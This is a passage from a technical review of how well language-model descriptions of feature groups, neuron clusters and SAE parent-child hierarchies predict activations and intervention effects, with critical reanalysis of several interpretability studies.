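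The labelled groups had seven attempts per pair, the random features had three, and the most influential features had one. For US states, the difference in attempts can't explain the whole gap. If seven random attempts each had an independent 4.6% chance of success, about 28% of pairs would succeed at least once. The fairest comparison is between the row for all three kinds of group and the row for single random sets, because neither involves any choice. The labelled groups do better in every domain, but with only six successes out of 90 in books and four out of 90 in paintings.

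The random figures for US states are also inconsistent. The table lists a success rate of 0.7% for the best of three sets and 4.6% for the average set, but the best can't succeed less often than the average. Another table in the same appendix gives a random success rate of 0.2% before the strength search, so the 4.6% may come from a different version of the scoring rule. If 4.6% is right, the best of three sets would succeed for between 4.6% and 13.8% of pairs even without the search. The labelled groups would still succeed far more often than the random sets, but the published gap would be too large.

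The comparison with the most influential features has similar but smaller problems. For products, the appendix reports a success rate of 50.0% for the labelled groups instead of 41.7%. The appendix lists 132 pairs, but its percentages and counts fit a sample of 90, which would explain the difference. For paintings, the comparison covers only 56 of the 90 pairs. The labelled groups succeeded on 16.1% of these and the most influential features on 7.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The evidence is therefore strong for states and books, fairly good for products and weak for paintings.

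Some reported successes are also modest. Birardi and Paulo count their swap of Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* for Monet's *Water Lilies* as a success, although "Claude" reached a probability of only about 6% and "Georges" remained the likelier answer for most of the generated text. For US states, the best combination raised the new answer's score and lowered the old one's at the first generated token in 34.9% of pairs, and 80% of those pairs were successes. Pairs that met both conditions and succeeded therefore make up about 28% of all pairs, and well under half of the reported successes.

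### Losing the old answer is weak evidence

Random features removed the original answer nearly as well as labelled ones, and often better. At the default settings, random sets removed it in 83% of the runs on US states, compared with 93% for the labelled groups. For books, random sets removed it in 88% of runs and labelled groups in 64%. Birardi and Paulo conclude that almost any sufficiently large change to the model can suppress an answer, while producing a particular new answer requires features that carry the right information. A study that only ablates a group and reports a drop in the right answer therefore needs a random control to provide much evidence about the label.

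The combinations also show that a label can correctly describe when a group activates and still mislead someone who wants to change the output. For books, the intermediate and answer groups alone succeeded in 66.7% of pairs. When the researchers added the groups for the character named in the prompt, success fell to 5.6%. These groups presumably respond to the character, but they represent the model's input, and amplifying them interferes with the answer.

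Failed swaps can reveal a description that is too broad. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model produced "Kansas is Hutchinson", naming a Kansas city that isn't the capital. The features in the Kansas group seem to represent Kansas cities in general. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, amplifying the company group made the model write the product name "Rift" and never the founder's name. "Company" was probably the wrong label for features that represent a product. Both explanations are guesses based on single cases, but a judge model that only matched labels to texts could easily have missed the problem.

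### Human groups on the Dallas prompt

Only one of these graphs, the one for Dallas, has a published set of human-made groups. Birardi and Paulo used the Dallas graph as the target for the other 49 states, so each swap was meant to make the model answer "Austin". The swap worked for 40 of the 49 states with their own groups and for 38 with the human-made groups. A difference of two states is too small to show which set of groups works better.

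In each swap, the comparison between human and automatic groups covers only the features to amplify. The features to suppress always came from the automatic pipeline, because the other 49 graphs have no human groups. If the automatic groups are unusually good at suppressing the old answer, the results for the human groups also improve.

The human groups were smaller, and successful swaps with them needed less amplification. The Dallas graph has 1,182 features. The pipeline put 458 of them into eight groups, while the human annotator put about 22 into five. On average, an attempt amplified 4 features with the human groups and 97 with the automatic groups. The median amplification strength for successful swaps was 2.0 with the human groups and 4.1 with the automatic groups. A reader who wants to know which features matter for the answer would probably learn more from the human groups.

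The main text reports that a "random control" succeeded from none of the 49 states. According to the appendix, this control used the same 22 features as the human groups, rather than random ones, but with the groups' names shuffled. It also used the same seven combinations and strength search, so it tests the names better than random features would. But shuffling also changed which features the researchers amplified, because they select groups by name. The features in the shuffled attempts had less than a third of the influence of those in the human attempts (0.004 against 0.014), which could account for some of the failures.

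The most influential features did little better here. The top 100 succeeded from six states, the top 21 from three and the top 200 from one. In an earlier version of the experiment, these sets had succeeded from 69%, 63% and 82% of the states, respectively. Birardi and Paulo had mistakenly used the pipeline's labels to select features from these sets, which also gave each set seven attempts instead of one. They attribute the difference to this selection. The labels may be good at separating helpful features from harmful ones, or seven attempts may be much better than one. Seven attempts with shuffled names never worked, which favours the first explanation. A cleaner test would keep the top 100 features, divide them at random into groups of the same sizes, and allow the same seven combinations.

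### Grouping neurons by their inputs and effects

Birardi and Paulo find a feature's role from its activations on a few prompts, while Arora and colleagues use causes and effects more directly. Their system, ADAG, works on ordinary MLP neurons rather than SAE features, but its method for writing and scoring descriptions of groups would also work for transcoder features. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

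ADAG gives each neuron an attribution profile for each prompt. The profile has two parts. The input attribution estimates how much each token of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation $m$. For token $i$, with the numbers $x^{(i)}$ that represent it in the model, it is

$$\text{Attr}_i = x^{(i)} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x^{(i)}}.$$

The output contribution estimates how much the neuron adds to the score $y_j$ that the model gives to each likely next token $j$:

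$$\text{Contrib}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}.$$

A neuron in the Dallas circuit might have a high input attribution for "Dallas", a positive contribution to "Austin" and a negative one to "Oklahoma". Lists of activating texts would show only the token on which the neuron is active and the tokens around it, which is often not enough to explain the activation. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

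To group the neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity between two neurons' input attributions, and separately between their output contributions. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3/1.2 = 0.45, while an ordinary average would be 0.60. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, the output similarity is negative and the result is 0, however similar their input attributions are. ADAG then averages the results over the prompts on which both neurons appear and applies spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network into closely connected groups. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

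As intended, using the harmonic mean to form 64 groups left almost no pairs of neurons in the same group with entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10–23% of pairs for three standard clustering methods. The groups still weren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and around 0 means overlapping ones.

ADAG describes the inputs and outputs of a group separately. It first averages the members' profiles. For the inputs, a language model reads the prompts with the most important tokens marked and proposes a description. A second model uses the description to predict the importance of every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, as in the simulation test for single neurons. For the outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompts and the group's contribution to each likely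 next token, scaled from −10 to 10. It writes a description, then separately predicts the contributions from the description alone. ADAG generates several descriptions of each kind and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Another model then combines the best two into a short label.

This is one of the few methods that scores a description of what a group does as well as when it is active. Arora and colleagues compared the machine-written descriptions with those of a human expert on eight groups that people had made for the Dallas prompt:

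| Average correlation over eight groups | Human description | Machine description |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Output contribution | 0.65 | 0.81 |

ADAG's lead over the human expert on outputs is probably exaggerated. ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score used in the comparison, while the human expert seems to have written one description for each group. The scores also seem to come from the prompts that the describing model read, not from held-out ones. Because they are based on a group's average profile, they could miss a member with an unusual profile. The short labels that readers eventually see were not scored separately.

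### Labels that predict effects, and labels that don't

Interventions provide a separate check on those labels. On the Dallas prompt, Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues set a group called "capital city first token" to zero, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. This is good evidence for the label, because the model still identified the right state and failed only at the step described by the label. When they set "Dallas Texas" to zero, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%, which is consistent with the model being less certain of the state. A third group seemed to suppress southern capitals. Without it, "Austin" rose to 98.4%, which fits the label but is a small change.

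Most groups had little effect when the researchers removed them one at a time. The main results don't compare these groups with random groups of neurons. This matters more for the fall in "Austin" than for the change to "Texas", which a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce.

The second experiment concerns a prompt that sometimes makes Llama give harmful medical advice. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on about 150 variants of the prompt and divided the neurons into 20 groups. They then zeroed or doubled the activations of one group at a time, generated 50 responses for each intervention, and had a language model judge whether the advice was harmful. Without intervention, 28% of the responses were harmful.

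One group's label, about redirecting the user to safety, predicted the group's effect well. Setting the group to zero raised the harmful share to 88%, and doubling it lowered the share to 20%. The increase is much too large to be noise, although zeroing the group also raised the share of incoherent responses from about 5% to 21%. Doubling another group raised the harmful share to 90%, but its label mostly refers to wording in the prompt, so nobody could have predicted from it whether the group would make the advice more or less harmful.

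Removing two of the groups had the opposite effect from what their labels suggested. One group's label was about deflecting questions for medication safety, so removing the group should have made the advice more harmful, but none of the 50 responses was harmful. Another group's label was about framing unsafe advice, and removing that group doubled the harmful share to 56%. The activation evidence had also suggested that removing the first group would make the advice more harmful, since across the prompt variants the model gave harmful advice less often when that group's attribution was higher (r = −0.57).

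One possible reason is that a group can have several functions. Arora and colleagues suggest this for a different group, whose removal also eliminated harmful responses. They think the group helps the model follow instructions in general, so removing it may stop the model from answering the request. They report the five groups out of 20 that had notable effects, so these aren't a representative sample, but they show that inferring an effect from a plausible label is risky.

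### Changing a search query

O'Neill and colleagues tested their feature families in a search engine for scientific papers. The engine turns a question into an embedding and returns the ten papers whose abstracts have the most similar embeddings. The SAE can split the question's embedding into features, so a user can weaken or strengthen a feature and search again. This amounts to subtracting the feature's direction from the embedding or adding more of it.

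They first tested single features on 50 questions from each field. For each question, they set one active feature to zero and raised an unrelated one. A language model then compared the old and new search results and chose from five options which feature the researchers had weakened or strengthened. As a baseline, another model rewrote the question to make the same change. For the same amount of change to the question, the language model identified the feature more accurately after feature edits than after rewrites. Its accuracy was about 20% higher when the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings was 0.75.

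For families, the researchers changed the parent feature and all its children by the same amount and used the family's description as the correct option. Accuracy was about the same as for single features. But editing a family beat rewriting the question only when the researchers weakened the family, not when they strengthened it.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that weakening every member removes a topic thoroughly, while a user who wants more of a general topic doesn't need all its narrow subtopics. This seems plausible for the invented galaxy family from earlier. A user who wants fewer papers about galaxies would be happy to lose spiral galaxies, dwarf galaxies and galactic bars together. But strengthening all of these would move the question towards an unusual combination of topics that few papers cover. The family's description can therefore be a good guide to what weakening the group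 removes, but a worse guide to what strengthening it adds.

The success with weakening is encouraging, but O'Neill and colleagues didn't compare editing the whole family with editing only its parent, so the parent alone might produce most of the effect. They also chose families whose descriptions already predicted activations well, so the result doesn't apply to spurious families.

This test is also less independent than intervening on a language model. If a feature is active on an abstract, its direction is part of the SAE's reconstruction of that abstract's embedding. Adding that direction to a question's embedding therefore tends to retrieve abstracts that activate the feature, almost by construction. In a language model, later layers process the change, so the group's effect can differ considerably from what the activating texts suggest.

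### The missing step in capital-city prompts

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, the language model could have guessed the names of the 97 intermediate state and country groups from the prompts. Patel and colleagues' intervention tests whether the features in those groups help Gemma 2 2B find the capital.

The researchers set each group's activations to zero in one run and doubled them in another. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the correct capital and doubling them raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered the prompt correctly. The test covers slightly fewer than 97 groups because the researchers left out a few prompts where their automatic matching had missed the group's name, such as when the group was called "Portuguese" instead of "Portugal".

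The rise after doubling is the better evidence, because an answer can easily disappear for reasons unrelated to the label, as Birardi and Paulo's random sets show. Raising the probability of the right capital on a prompt that the model had got wrong is harder to do by accident. But Patel and colleagues show the effects only in a chart with one point per prompt. They don't give an average effect or compare these groups with random ones or with other named groups in the same graph. Doubling a group called "capital", for example, might also raise the probability of "Austin". A stronger test would be to replace the Texas group with one from another prompt and see whether the answer changes to match.

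The same kind of intervention would especially help with the uninformative labels in the arithmetic graphs. Changing a "digits" group might alter the last digit of the answer, its rough size or both, and any of these results would allow a more informative label.

### Members that a successful intervention can miss

Intervening on a group can change the model's answer as expected even if the group's description doesn't fit all its members. In a group of 60 features called "Texas", 20 might respond mainly to something else on ordinary text and contribute little to the answer "Austin". The intervention would still succeed, even though the description fits those 20 features poorly.

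In one case, with Facebook as the target, Birardi and Paulo varied the number of features they amplified. Amplifying the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features never produced Mark Zuckerberg's name, while amplifying all 67 did. Some of the 67 may still have been unnecessary, and some may not respond to Facebook in other texts.

This is a real concern for Birardi and Paulo's method, because the names come from a few short probes about the same topic as the original prompt. A feature that peaks on "Texas" in those probes might respond to several unrelated things in web text. Birardi and Paulo accept this and aim for names that are right for one family of prompts. Within such a family, the features are quite stable. When they reworded the prompts without changing the answer, the features peaked on the same kind of token at least 93% of the time.

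The names are less stable when the question changes. When a feature appears in the graphs for two different entities, the pipeline sometimes gives it unrelated names. This happened to 7% of such features for US states, 18% for products, 19% for paintings and 40% for books. Birardi and Paulo suspect that difficulty matching literary names inflated the figure for books. Books also had the highest success rate for swaps, so a swap can work very well on one prompt even if the group's features get unrelated names on another.

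Researchers could measure this by taking the groups from successful swaps and collecting ordinary web text that activates each member. They could then mix in hard negatives and use a judge model to test whether the group's label fits each text. None of these four studies reports such a score for the individual members of the groups it changed.

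## Whether a parent feature's description covers its children

Researchers could use a parent feature's existing description for the whole family instead of writing a new one, but only if it fits what the children respond to. The best published result comes from a 2026 SAE designed to learn links between parents and children. A judge model classified the child as a narrower version of its parent in 77% of the links it checked.

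A parent and child can agree in their activations or in their labels. Their activations agree if the parent is active whenever the child is. *Tree SAE* measures this with activation coverage, the share of the child's activating texts that also activate the parent:

$$\frac{|N_p \cap N_c|}{|N_c|}$$

The labels of a parent and child agree if the child's description is a narrower version of the parent's. Neither kind of agreement guarantees that the parent's description covers the child in the sense defined earlier, which replaces $N_p$ with $D$, the texts that fit the description. The two formulas would give the same value if the parent's description fitted exactly the texts that activate the parent. In real SAEs, a parent's description can fit a child's texts when the parent isn't active on them, and a parent can be active on all of a child's texts when its description fits none of them.

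### Feature absorption

Training pushes an ordinary SAE to leave the parent inactive when a child is active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and explained it with the word "short". Suppose an SAE has one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", whose activations contain the two directions $s$ (starts with S) and $t$ (the word itself). If each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty, representing $s + t$ with two features adds $2\lambda$. The SAE can instead change the direction of the "short" feature from $t$ to $s + t$ and leave the general feature off, which gives an equally good reconstruction and adds only $\lambda$. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty but limits how many features can be active, so leaving the general feature off makes room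 for another feature.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. The first was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the four were independent, an SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made the second feature active only when the first was also active. The SAE's version of the first feature stopped activating on inputs that contained both, which were a fifth of the inputs where it should have activated. The SAE's direction for the second feature became the sum of the two features' true directions.

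The same thing happens in real SAEs. In one for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 detects tokens that start with S (F1 of 0.81), but it isn't active on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. To test whether feature 1085 carries the missing first-letter information, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to find the "starts with S" direction in the model's activations. Feature 1085 points in that direction about a fifth as much as feature 6510 does, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", and the effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature. They found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language model SAEs they tested.

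A parent feature's description can still cover its children despite absorption. A describing model that reads texts with "sand", "sister" and "seven" will probably write "words starting with S", which also covers "short", a word the parent doesn't fire on. The description then fits the family better than it fits the parent. In a detection test of the parent, a judge that accepts "short" is marked wrong, even though the word belongs to the family.

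A parent feature's description is less likely to cover its children when the children take over the typical cases. Suppose a fruit feature is no longer active on apples, bananas and oranges, because each has its own feature, but is still active on figs and lychees. A description based on the parent's activating texts might be "uncommon fruit", which is accurate for the parent but covers none of the three children. It is usually a good idea to also give the describing model some texts that don't activate the parent, but here that could make such a description more likely, because texts about apples would appear as counterexamples.

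Absorption also affects which families researchers find. A method that looks for co-activation after training can't link a fully absorbed child to its parent, because the two are never active together. The families it finds therefore omit some children whose parents would be hardest to describe correctly.

### When a shared direction is cheaper than separate ones

Sparsity can also favour the opposite, where a parent direction replaces its children. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for when this happens. They call this absorption too, which is confusing because in the "short" example a child took over from its parent.

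Their model has one parent direction $v$ and $K$ children. Child $i$ has the direction

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i,$$

where $v$ and the $r_i$ have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ from the parent. Each child is active independently with the same probability, and an input with $k$ active children is the sum of their directions:

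$$x = kv + \alpha \sum_{i \text{ active}} r_i$$

The cost is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ for every active feature. Using a separate feature for each active child gives a perfect reconstruction and costs $\lambda k$. Using only the parent direction costs $\lambda$ for the single feature, plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$ for the missing details. The parent is at least as cheap when $\lambda + \alpha^2 k \leq \lambda k$, which means that $\lambda$ has to reach the threshold

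$$\lambda_c(k, \alpha) = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.50 with two active children and about 0.31 with five. With one active child there is no threshold, because the parent uses as many features as the child and reconstructs the input less well. In families like those in *Tree SAE*, children are seldom active together, so $k$ would nearly always be 1 and the formula would give no reason to prefer the shared direction.

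Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also consider using the parent together with features for some of the children's details. At any given $\lambda$, at least one of the pure options has a loss as low or lower. The model and the "short" example therefore both imply that an SAE trained for sparsity doesn't lower its loss by having a parent and its children active on the same input.

Across 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, the formula's predicted threshold was never off by more than 5.3%. Because this check compares the same two losses that the formula comes from, it mostly confirms that the most common number of active children is a good substitute for the whole distribution. A harder test used trained TopK SAEs, which switched from one arrangement to the other within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 cases. The four exceptions were all in families of 16, where the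 SAEs kept a parent feature alongside the children's details.

For real language, they took families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and examined SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model. For each family $F$ with $K_F$ children, they calculated

$$\text{gap}(F) = s_{\text{parent}}(F) - \frac{1}{K_F}\sum_{j=1}^{K_F} s_{\text{child},j}(F),$$

where each $s$ measures how closely the SAE's decoder directions match a direction for that concept in the model's activations. If the theory is right, families with a lower threshold should have a larger gap, so the correlation between the two should be negative. After controlling for family size, it was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11 for the 50 families they used to develop the measure. They then fixed the method and tried it on new families. The correlations were −0.61 for 75 families at layer 6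 and −0.91 for 41 families at layer 11. Replacing the real children with children from other families didn't reproduce either result (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 random draws).

The replication on new families is reassuring, especially because the test was not the preregistered one. The preregistered measure scored individual texts, and it was replaced after family size turned out to dominate it. The replacement computes the family's direction differently at layers 6 and 11, and the layer 6 version does not significantly beat the random siblings at layer 11 (p = 0.108).

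*HiPACE* examines where an SAE is likely to have a shared direction, but doesn't test whether a description of that direction could cover the children. In another of its experiments, adding the parent direction to the model's activations made the model favour words for the parent category, but adding a child direction had the same median effect, which suggests that the parent isn't special.

### Forcing the parent to be active

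Researchers can design an SAE so that a child feature is active only when its parent is. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) does this with a hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE. Each feature of an ordinary TopK SAE has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 child features. The small SAE runs only when its parent is active, and only one of its children can be active at a time. If the parent responds to dogs, the child might add what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. The reconstruction is the sum of the parent's contribution and the child's.

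They trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B reading Wikipedia in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed these activations better than ordinary SAEs, showed less absorption on the first-letter test, and had fewer duplicate features across languages. When the researchers compared the eight strongest features at the end of an English sentence with the eight strongest at the end of its French translation, an average of 8.4 of the 16 appeared in only one list, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE.

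The evidence that the children's meanings fall under their parent's consists of examples. In the main example, a "marriage" feature has children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. "Marriage" describes all three reasonably well, although one of the texts that activate the children most strongly is about a proposed tie-up involving the software company Oracle. Another parent responds to airports, and its children respond to US airports, the word "airport" and the size of airports. These examples are encouraging, but Muchane and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often a parent's description fails.

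*Tree SAE* uses a similar rule in a deeper structure. It arranges its features in two or four layers, and each feature can have one parent in an earlier layer. If the parent is inactive, the SAE sets the child's activation to zero. The training loss also requires the features up to each layer to reconstruct the input without later layers. During training, children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens move to parents that need more help with reconstruction.

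### Perfect activation coverage without shared meaning

*Tree SAE* mainly argues that activation coverage alone can't show that two features are related. One reason is that some features are active very often. Feature 3098 in one of the Tree SAEs is active on about 20% of tokens and has no meaning that the researchers could identify, yet almost any rarer feature with a clear meaning has perfect activation coverage with it as the parent.

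A less obvious failure involves feature 1343, which mainly responds to expressions of time such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". Its activation coverage of feature 15275, which responds to words like "Republican" and "Democrat", is 1, but the parent is only weakly active on these words. A describing model that reads the parent's strongest texts would probably write "expressions of time", which fits none of the political texts, so the description's coverage of this child would be 0.

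To exclude such pairs, *Tree SAE* adds a reconstruction condition. The researchers train a linear classifier to detect when the child is active, and use its weights $d_c^*$ as the true direction of the child's concept. They then compare this direction with the decoder directions of the child, $d_c$, and the parent, $d_p$:

$$S(p, c) = \min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p)$$

The score is the lower of the child's and the parent's similarities, so it is high only if both features help to reconstruct the child's concept. If the child's similarity were 0.7 and the parent's were 0.02, the score would be 0.02. The political child of the time feature gets a low score, while two children that respond to particular kinds of time expression get some of the highest.

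The researchers applied both conditions to SAEs for GPT-2 Small. They sampled 100 parents from the more frequent half of each SAE's features and identified their children. A pair counted as hierarchical only if the parent and the child were both among the five features most similar to the child's true direction. Tree SAEs had many more such pairs than ordinary TopK SAEs, and also did better than Matryoshka SAEs, which train a nested series of dictionaries so that the earliest features have to be broad. But this comparison favours Tree SAEs, since their training loss encourages this alignment between parents and children. The test also measures directions rather than meanings, and some pairs in Tree SAEs failed it.

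### Asking a judge whether the labels fit

Both the H-SAE and Tree SAE allow only one parent per child. *Tree SAE* mentions features that respond to a combination such as "red triangle", and a parent called "red" would describe only half of that combination. *When Trees Are Not Enough* introduces the Adaptive Graph SAE, in which a feature can have zero to three parents.

The method assesses each possible set of parents as a whole and keeps it only if it meets three conditions. All the parents must be active together on at least 40% of the child's activations. Their combined contribution must resemble the child's more closely than the contribution of any smaller subset of them or any other candidate set of the same size. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what the parents achieve. Further training then uses the resulting links to move whatever a child has absorbed from its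 parents back to them, and the method looks for links again.

In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the SAE had 30,720 features. About 65% had no parents or children, and only 23% had a parent. Even if every parent's description were perfect, most features would still need their own descriptions.

The researchers then tested whether the links make sense when the features are described in words. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly published language model, described each feature from fifteen texts, including the ten that activated it most strongly. The researchers fixed these descriptions before the same model judged a sample of links, which included 800 children with one parent, 400 with two and 400 with three. For one parent, the model received both descriptions and three activating texts for each feature, and decided whether the child's concept was a subset or a more specific version of the parent's.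 For several parents, it received only the descriptions and decided whether the parents together covered the child's core meaning. It had to answer no if any parent was irrelevant.

The researchers also tested each link on new activations. A link passed this prediction test if the parents predicted the child's contribution to the reconstruction better than the alternatives did. The table gives the percentage of links that passed and each SAE's absorption score, where lower is better.

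| SAE | Absorption | Prediction, one parent | Labels, one parent | Prediction, several parents | Labels, several parents | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Graph SAE | 9.2 | 99.8% | 76.9% | 97.0% | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| HSAE | 10.2 | 92.9% | 56.9% | – | – | 51.1% |
| Ordinary SAE, links added after training | 51.4 | 71.5% | 69.1% | 32.6% | 58.3% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka SAE, several parents allowed | 12.7 | 60.4% | 30.4% | 35.4% | 35.0% | 25.4% |
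| Tree SAE | 5.1 | 24.6% | 23.3% | – | – | 18.8% |

The HSAE in this table is a 2026 design by Luo and colleagues, different from the H-SAE described above. The last column also includes a test of whether the child adds anything to the reconstruction beyond what its parents contribute.

For the Adaptive Graph SAE, nearly every link with one parent passed the prediction test, but the judge rejected almost a quarter of them. Someone who relied on the activations would accept the rejected links, even though the parent's description doesn't cover the child. Some rejections are probably due to a poor label for one of the features, and others to links with no meaning a reader would recognise.

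The ordinary SAE shows the reverse when a child has several parents. The judge accepted 58.3% of these links, but only 32.6% passed the prediction test. Two features can easily have labels from the same topic even if one doesn't help much to predict the other. Researchers who have only the labels could therefore build a sensible-looking hierarchy that the SAE's activations don't support.

Tree SAE has the least absorption but the lowest label score. Reducing absorption therefore isn't enough to make a parent's description cover its children, even though absorption is one reason it might not. I wouldn't treat the 23.3% as conclusive about Tree SAE, though, because the developers of the Adaptive Graph SAE trained this version themselves, on a different language model from the one in the original paper, and it had fewer active features than its competitors.

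The Adaptive Graph SAE's label scores vary somewhat with the setting. On biomedical abstracts, the judge accepted 73.8% of links with one parent and 65.5% of those with several. On Qwen3.5-2B-Base, another language model, the figures were 65.5% and 74.4%, respectively.

The child with three parents described earlier responds to mentions of appellants in lawsuits. One parent responds to language about appeal courts, another to forms of the word "appeal", including some unrelated to law, and the third to terms for the parties in a case. Any one parent's description would be roughly true of the child but incomplete. The best single parent accounts for only 25% of the child's contribution to the reconstruction, compared with 55% for all three, so a description built from all three labels should be much more informative.

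This label test is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a parent's description on its children, but a very broad parent can pass too easily, as "recipes" would in the food website example. The researchers also don't report how often the judge accepts randomly paired features. The judge doesn't accept every pair, since it rejected most of the Matryoshka and Tree SAE links, but the rate for random pairs would make 76.9% much easier to interpret.

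The other weakness is that the judge compares the parent with only the child's label and at most three of the child's texts, so it could miss a misleading label, as in member matching. The researchers could already measure coverage directly by testing the parent's description on new texts from the child and on hard negatives.

### Hierarchies in image models

The results so far all come from language models. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six SAE designs on images instead. They trained the SAEs on the outputs of CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and on image data inside Gemma 4 E2B. For designs without explicit links, they linked features by how often one was active given the other, using 500,000 images, and then scored the links on another 500,000.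 They used seven measures:

| Measure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | How similar the images that activate a feature are, with strong activations counting more |
| Hierarchical abstractness | How often the child has a higher monosemanticity score than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the strongest images of a parent's children are to one another |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is, the same quantity as activation coverage |
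| Activation dominance | When both are active, how often the parent is at least as strong as the child |
| Refinement frequency | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent tends to be stronger when its strongest child is stronger |

Under the second measure, a feature is specific if the images it is active on are all alike. A parent for tennis should be active on a wider variety of images than its child for tennis rackets. If there were no real hierarchy, the child would be more specific about half the time.

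For the H-SAE, hierarchical abstractness was near zero, so the parents were almost always more specific than their children. Grandien and colleagues inspected the features and found that the children either were more abstract than their parents or had no clear interpretation. The H-SAE still did well on activation implication, because its design guarantees that the parent is active whenever a child is. A description of one of these parents would be too narrow for its children.

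A child that is active only when its parent is can still measure as broader than the parent, possibly because the measure gives more weight to strong activations. For example, if a parent is strongly active on tennis and weakly active on many unrelated scenes, a child could be most active on those unrelated scenes. This would be the same problem as with the political child of the time feature.

The result shows that the H-SAE's rules aren't enough to produce a meaningful hierarchy, though the H-SAEs trained on Wikipedia text may not have the same fault. The measure also uses the similarity of image embeddings in place of human judgement, although Grandien and colleagues checked their measures of structure against ImageNet's hierarchy of categories.

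Ordinary TopK SAEs did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so their features can form sensible families. But even when a parent and child were both active, the parent tended to activate more weakly when the child activated more strongly, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. The Matryoshka SAEs and the H-SAE had the same problem. If language models' SAEs behave similarly, a sample of the texts that activate a parent most strongly will tend to leave out the clearest examples of its children. Sampling from the parent's whole range of activation strengths should help with this too.

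Some families in the image SAEs would be awkward to describe even with a good sample. In a Matryoshka SAE trained on CLIP, one parent's children respond to swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look nothing alike, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to the word "pool" in CLIP's captions. In another family, angels appear among the birds, probably because of their wings and feathers. "Birds" would describe nearly every child in that family well, but not the angels. "Things with wings" would cover the angels too, but it would also fit aeroplanes and butterflies.

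## Control experiments on the scoring methods

Researchers test group descriptions with the same judges, metrics and sampling rules they use for single features. Some controls on these tools have given worrying results. For example, features from a network that has learned nothing can get good description scores, and scores on several common metrics barely change when a description is far too broad. Hardly anyone has repeated these controls on groups.

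### Good scores for untrained networks

If description scores measure what a model has learned, they should drop when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained models and on copies with random weights. Some copies used the weights saved before training began. For others, they redrew the weights at random but kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh noise in place of each token, so a word had a different representation every time it appeared.

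Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random features from each SAE and then scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in small models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

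A random network still represents each word consistently, so an SAE can learn features for single words. In a random copy of the largest model, one feature's strongest activations are all on the word "small". Llama described it as adjectives of size, or nouns "being described in terms of their size". This description is too broad, but a test with random negatives would penalise it only if a negative contained another word for size.

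The features of trained and random models do differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Features in the random models mostly stayed limited to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs find something real in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing real there.

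In a group of features, the relation between the members may come from somewhere other than the network. An SAE for a random network might have separate features for "small", "large" and "tiny". A language model that sorts features by their descriptions would put these in a group called "size". That group could do very well in a matching test, although the network never learned that the words are related. Families based on co-activation have a similar problem, because words that often appear in the same abstract will activate their features together even in a random network. Neither Patel and colleagues nor O'Neill and colleagues repeated their grouping on a randomised model.

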